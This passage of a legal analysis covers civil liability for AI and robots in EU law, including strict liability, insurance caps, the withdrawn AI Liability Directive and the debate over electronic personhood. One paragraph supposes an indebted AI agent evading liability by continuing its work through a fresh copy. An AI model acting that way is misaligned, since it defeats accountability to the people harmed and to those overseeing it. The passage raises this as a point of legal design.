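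The group considered hacking separately. A victim can rarely identify the hacker, so ordinary liability may provide no compensation. The experts suggested that states might compensate people seriously injured through cybercrime the way they compensate victims of violent crime.

Zech sees a larger role for funds in the longer term. When many connected systems contribute to an accident, it may be impossible to prove which one caused it, and strict liability then fails because it still requires proof of causation. A fund or accident insurance could instead pay whenever the harm came from a listed type of system. The people who control such risks in general would finance it and be exempt from liability in return.

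That exemption gives contributors less reason to prevent accidents, because they no longer pay for the ones they cause. Zech would adjust contributions and let the insurer seek redress from those who broke their duties. The insurer would then face the difficulty of proof, but it could deal with it on more equal terms than an injured consumer could. Zech refers to Borges's chapter in the 2019 volume for a fuller analysis of the advantages and disadvantages of such schemes.

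### The Parliament's draft regulation of 2020

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on operators' liability for AI, and attached a complete draft. The draft answered several of the questions that the editors had left open:

- **Scope.** Operators of high-risk AI systems would be strictly liable. An annex would list these systems exhaustively, and the Commission would review it at least every six months.
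- **Defences.** Operators could not escape by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. Only an overwhelming outside event would excuse them.
- **Caps and insurance.** Liability would stop at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other harm, and operators would have to insure.
- **Other AI systems.** Liability would depend on fault, but the operator would have to disprove it.

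The rule on autonomy matches the editors' view that unpredictability is no excuse. The list avoids the uncertainty of a general test but needs constant revision.

The draft went further than the Expert Group by including significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. If the annex had listed software for selecting job applicants, an applicant it rejected for good reasons might have claimed lost earnings without having to show discrimination or any other wrong. Strict liability works for physical injuries because people are not supposed to injure each other, but employers are allowed to reject applicants.

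The rule for other AI systems applied even to private individuals, so the owner of a smart lawnmower might have had to prove that he had chosen, monitored and updated it properly.

Wagner mainly criticised the draft for targeting the operator instead of the manufacturer. The draft made frontend and backend operators jointly liable, and a manufacturer that keeps updating a car could count as a backend operator. But Zech points out that the draft's definition excluded backend operators whose liability was "already covered" by the Product Liability Directive, and that this exclusion can be read in two ways. It might exclude every producer to whom the directive applies, even if the victim cannot prove a defect, or it might exclude a producer only where the directive covers the particular damage. On the first reading, the owner of an autonomous car could be strictly liable while the company that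 controls its driving is not, which is the outcome Wagner objected to.

### The review that never took place

The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's draft. Its 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive dealt only with fault. Article 5 deferred strict liability and insurance to a Commission report on how the directive was working, due five years after the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The report would have considered whether strict liability was appropriate for operators of certain AI systems and whether they needed insurance, taking into account the effect on the spread of AI and especially on small businesses. Since states would have had two years to implement the directive, the report was at least seven years away when the Commission proposed it.

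There was a reasonable case for waiting, because a few years of accidents would have shown which machines cause serious harm and given insurers data for calculating premiums. But in the meantime, victims would have borne the losses whenever nobody was careless and no defect could be shown. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, which also removed the review.

Member states can still act on their own. The Expert Group thought most of them could largely carry out its recommendations on strict liability by extending their existing schemes, though they would also have to reconsider the defences in those schemes. Some traffic laws, for example, excuse the liable person if the accident was unavoidable, which works poorly when no human is in control. If a legislature extended such a law to delivery robots without changing the defences, an injured passer-by might end up arguing about whether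 anyone could have avoided the accident.

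## Why the authors rejected legal personhood for robots

Fault-based liability, strict liability and compulsory insurance all leave a human being or a company to pay for the harm a robot does. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider whether the robot could owe the damages itself. Wagner argued against this in the volume, and the Expert Group later advised against it. Lohsse and colleagues neither argued the point nor mentioned electronic persons in their introduction.

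### Paragraph 59(f) and the open letter

The European Parliament made the request in paragraph 59(f) of the resolution, for at least the most sophisticated robots and only "in the long run". The paragraph adds "possibly" applying electronic personality wherever robots make autonomous decisions or otherwise deal independently with third parties. That is much broader, since a program that buys and sells goods deals with third parties without injuring anyone. The paragraph does not specify where a robot would get the money to pay, although the same list of options includes compensation funds.

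Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter to the Commission in March 2018 opposing legal personhood for robots. More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics had signed it by 13 April, the second day of the Münster colloquium, when Cuddy (2018) reported on it in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of the signatories, puts the number at 257 by 8 June.

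In the letter, which the technology site Gizmodo quotes at length, the signatories said Parliament had overestimated even the most advanced robots. They also rejected the claim that nobody could prove a human liable for what a self-learning machine does. They objected to each legal model for the new status. If the law treated robots like natural persons, they argued, robots would hold human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, which would conflict with the rights of humans. They thought the company model would not work either, because humans represent and direct a company. They also ruled out the trust, in which one person manages property for another.

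The objection about human rights concerns a status that Parliament had not requested. The law can create persons with few rights. Companies, for example, can own property and be sued without having all the rights of a human being. The objection about companies is more practical, because somebody would have to hire the robot's lawyer and decide whether to settle a claim. But a legislature could require each robot to have a human representative. The letter therefore does not show that electronic persons are impossible, and it is more useful to ask whether they would leave victims better or worse off.

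### Wagner's argument

Wagner treats legal personhood as a tool. The law decides what counts as a person, and no degree of biological, intellectual or ethical likeness to humans determines that status. Companies have no minds, but the law lets them own property and owe debts because this is useful. On this view, a legislature could make a simple robot a person and refuse the status to a highly intelligent one, depending on how the status would affect accidents and compensation.

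Wagner expects legal personhood for robots to do harm. A robot has no assets, so a victim who wins in court would collect nothing. The manufacturer and the user would be protected from claims, much as shareholders are from a company's creditors, so they would lose their financial reason to prevent accidents. The robot would not become more careful either, because in Wagner's view robots do not respond to the threat of damages and never will.

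To ensure that electronic persons could pay damages, their supporters suggested that manufacturers, users or both should pay into a fund for victims. Wagner compares this to the minimum capital that the law may require of a company, but thinks compulsory insurance would be more efficient. If a courier company had to set aside €1 million for each of its 200 robots, it would tie up €200 million, although few of the robots would ever cause a serious accident. An insurer could cover the whole fleet for premiums that reflect the average loss.

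But insurance only solves the problem up to the policy limit. Suppose a delivery robot rolls into the road, a bus swerves to avoid it, and the passengers' injuries cost €3 million. The robot is an electronic person with €1 million of insurance and no other assets. The passengers receive €1 million and bear the other €2 million themselves, even if they could prove that the manufacturer sold a defective robot.

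The limit also weakens the incentive to make robots safer. Suppose each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such an accident during its life, and a better sensor costing €1,500 would remove that risk. The sensor is worth fitting because it prevents an average loss of €3,000 per robot, but only €1,000 of that saving goes to the insurer. Even if the insurer passes on its whole saving in lower premiums, neither the manufacturer nor the courier company has a financial reason to fit the sensor.

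A legislature could raise the compulsory cover to €3 million. The passengers would then get full compensation, but the manufacturer or the courier company would pay the premiums, just as it would if the robot were not a person. The legislature could instead allow the passengers to sue the manufacturer and the courier company for the missing €2 million. That would restore the claims they have under existing law and leave the electronic person with little purpose. Müller (2019) made the same point in a German journal of technology law, arguing that insurance and funds fit into established rules on liability without an electronic person.

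Wagner accepts that there may be reasons to limit what manufacturers and users owe, but argues that legislators should then debate a cap and impose it directly rather than hide it in the concept of an electronic person. A hidden cap is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 52 of the 2017 resolution, which states that, except for damage to property, the law should not restrict the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human caused the harm. The bus passengers would lose two thirds of their compensation for more or less that reason.

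The passengers might be better off with an electronic person if nobody was careless and nobody can prove a defect. Existing law may then give them nothing, whereas a robot that had to pay for all the harm it caused would provide €1 million. However, the improvement comes from strict liability and insurance. If the courier company were strictly liable and carried the same insurance, the passengers would get the same €1 million and could claim the rest from the company's own assets.

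A courier company can already put its robots into a subsidiary with little money, so Wagner's worry about shielding from liability applies to ordinary companies too. Electronic persons could also shield the manufacturer, which today remains liable for defects no matter who runs the robot.

### When Wagner would reconsider

All of this assumes a closed product, with hardware and software sold together. If firms unbundle them, Wagner thinks it would be unacceptable to make victims find out which component caused the accident. An electronic person would give victims a single defendant, a "one-stop-shop". The robot's insurer would pay them and then have to prove whether the hardware manufacturer, the programmer or the user was responsible. If it could not, it would bear the loss.

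Autonomous machines can record what they do, and the recordings may show which component failed. Wagner advises against creating electronic persons until this simpler approach has proved inadequate.

The Expert Group proposed another way to help the same victims. If several firms cooperate in supplying parts of one "commercial and technological unit", and the victim can show that one of the parts caused the damage but not which, each firm would be liable for the full amount. Courts would consider whether the firms market the parts together, how far the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific the combination is. This would help someone injured by a robot whose hardware and navigation software come from two partner firms. It would not help if the user had combined products from firms that did not cooperate, so Wagner's idea still has some use there.

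### Koch, Karner and the Expert Group

Even if legislators wanted to protect the people behind a robot, victims might challenge that protection. The Expert Group cites Koch's chapter in the volume when it warns of attempts at "piercing the electronic veil". The phrase adapts a term from company law, where courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" and make shareholders pay a company's debts. The bus passengers would have a strong reason to try this to recover the missing €2 million. They might spend years arguing about whether the robot's personhood should count, and the manufacturer could not be sure it was protected.

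Karner's chapter has a section headed "A need for an e-person?", and the Expert Group's eighth finding was that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for liability purposes. The group argued that harm from even fully autonomous technology generally comes from risks that the law can attribute to existing people or companies, and that where it does not, new laws aimed at individuals would be a better response than a new kind of person.

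The group accepted that an electronic person could in theory have obligations but no rights. This would be useless in practice, because whoever owes damages needs assets to pay them. *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2023) likewise treats the ability to own property as a condition of an AI's liability for harm. Once a robot can own property, legislators also have to decide how it acquires property and makes legally binding transactions.

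The group imagines a fully autonomous car that owes damages in place of its operator. Victims receive compensation only if somebody insures the car or gives it assets, and the group asks who would do so. If the money falls short, victims will go after the person who benefits from the car. If the money is enough to match what victims receive today, making the car a person is "a mere formality".

This is a good argument about how much compensation victims receive, but it leaves out how hard it is to get. An electronic person could pay the same amount and still spare the victim from having to find the right defendant, which is the advantage Wagner saw in the case of unbundling. The experts also limited their finding. They wrote that there was "currently" no need for AI personhood, and stressed that they took no position on the future of company law, such as whether an AI could sit on a company's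 board.

### The case for a limited status

Some lawyers who reject full personhood still want the law to recognise software agents for certain purposes. The German legal theorist Gunther Teubner made the best-known argument for this in 2018, when he proposed a partial legal status. Under his proposal, a software agent could conclude contracts on behalf of the person who uses it, as a human representative can. If the agent made a wrongful decision, that person would be liable as if a human helper had made it.

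In *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, Gruber (2015) argues that the law already recognises many kinds of partial legal subject, and that new ones can develop when technology creates new problems, above all in electronic commerce.

For accidents, Teubner's approach gives much the same result as the Expert Group's proposal on machines that replace human helpers. If a hospital's surgical robot makes a bad cut, the hospital pays under both. In Teubner's approach, the robot's legal status explains why the court can treat its decision as a wrong, but the robot needs no money of its own. Wagner's objections that a robot would have no assets and would shield others from liability therefore do not apply to this part of Teubner's case. The status probably matters more for contracts, where a court may have to decide whether a user is bound by a deal that only the software chose to make.

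A more ambitious proposal is to organise certain machines like companies. The state would register each machine and require it to have capital and insurance. The people who build and run it would hold shares, and would receive its earnings and bear its losses in proportion to them. The machine would then have assets, and a victim would have a single defendant to sue. But if the shareholders can lose only what they put in, compensation is again capped, and in many cases they could achieve the same by setting up an ordinary company to own the machine.

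Forster and Rieder (2021) raise a different concern in *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, a study of legal personhood in history and in modern German law. They conclude that electronic personhood would be a paradigm shift that blurs the boundary between humans and machines. This concern carries little weight under Wagner's approach, since the law has long treated companies as persons without anyone mistaking them for humans. It is more plausible for machines that talk and act like humans.

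### Could a robot respond to the threat of damages?

Wagner's claim that robots will never respond to the threat of liability is the weakest step in the argument. A developer could program a delivery robot to count expected damages as a cost when it plans a route. If courts awarded more for injuries, the robot would choose quieter streets. But the developer decides whether to program it this way, so the law still has to give the developer a reason to do so. For this kind of robot, Wagner's conclusion holds even though "never" is too strong.

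The claim is harder to defend for an AI agent that manages money and makes long-term plans. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, first circulated in 2024, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let advanced AI systems with goals of their own make contracts, hold property and sue for harm done to them. In their view, an AI with something to lose has more reason to cooperate with people. If they are right, paying €1 million in damages could deter an agent that needs the money for its plans.

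Holding an agent liable for damages depends on the agent being unable to escape the debt. An agent that owes €2 million might continue its work through a new copy that owes nothing, unless the law treats the two as one person. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute told Gizmodo in 2018 that governments should be very careful about giving robots rights such as the vote, because robots can be mass-produced and replicated.

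Wagner's objection that personhood would shield manufacturers from liability applies even to an agent that responds perfectly to incentives. Its manufacturer can still make it safer, but has less reason to if only the agent pays. The case for making an agent liable is strongest where no identifiable person controls it, because the victim then has nobody else to sue. Someone injured by a delivery robot could sue its manufacturer or the courier company.

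### Official positions since 2020

The European Parliament abandoned its own idea of legal personhood for robots within four years. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the resolution that accompanied the draft regulation on operators, treats legal personality for AI systems as unnecessary and passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. On the same day, Parliament adopted a text on intellectual property which, according to Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future-oriented civil liability framework*, specifies that AI should not have legal personality.

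The Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, reopened the question in a discussion paper on 31 July 2025. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* quotes its concern that autonomous systems may cause harm for which "no natural or legal person is liable". The discussion paper describes legal personality for some AI systems as a potentially radical option. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) notes that the commission proposed no specific reform.

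The Law Commission wrote that it was "not clear presently" whether any AI systems were advanced enough to warrant legal personality, as Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* reports. It expected people to consider the option more if the technology progressed quickly enough. Wagner would probably object to basing personhood on how advanced a system is, because a more capable robot does not automatically have more money to pay its victims, and its manufacturer still needs a reason to make it safe.
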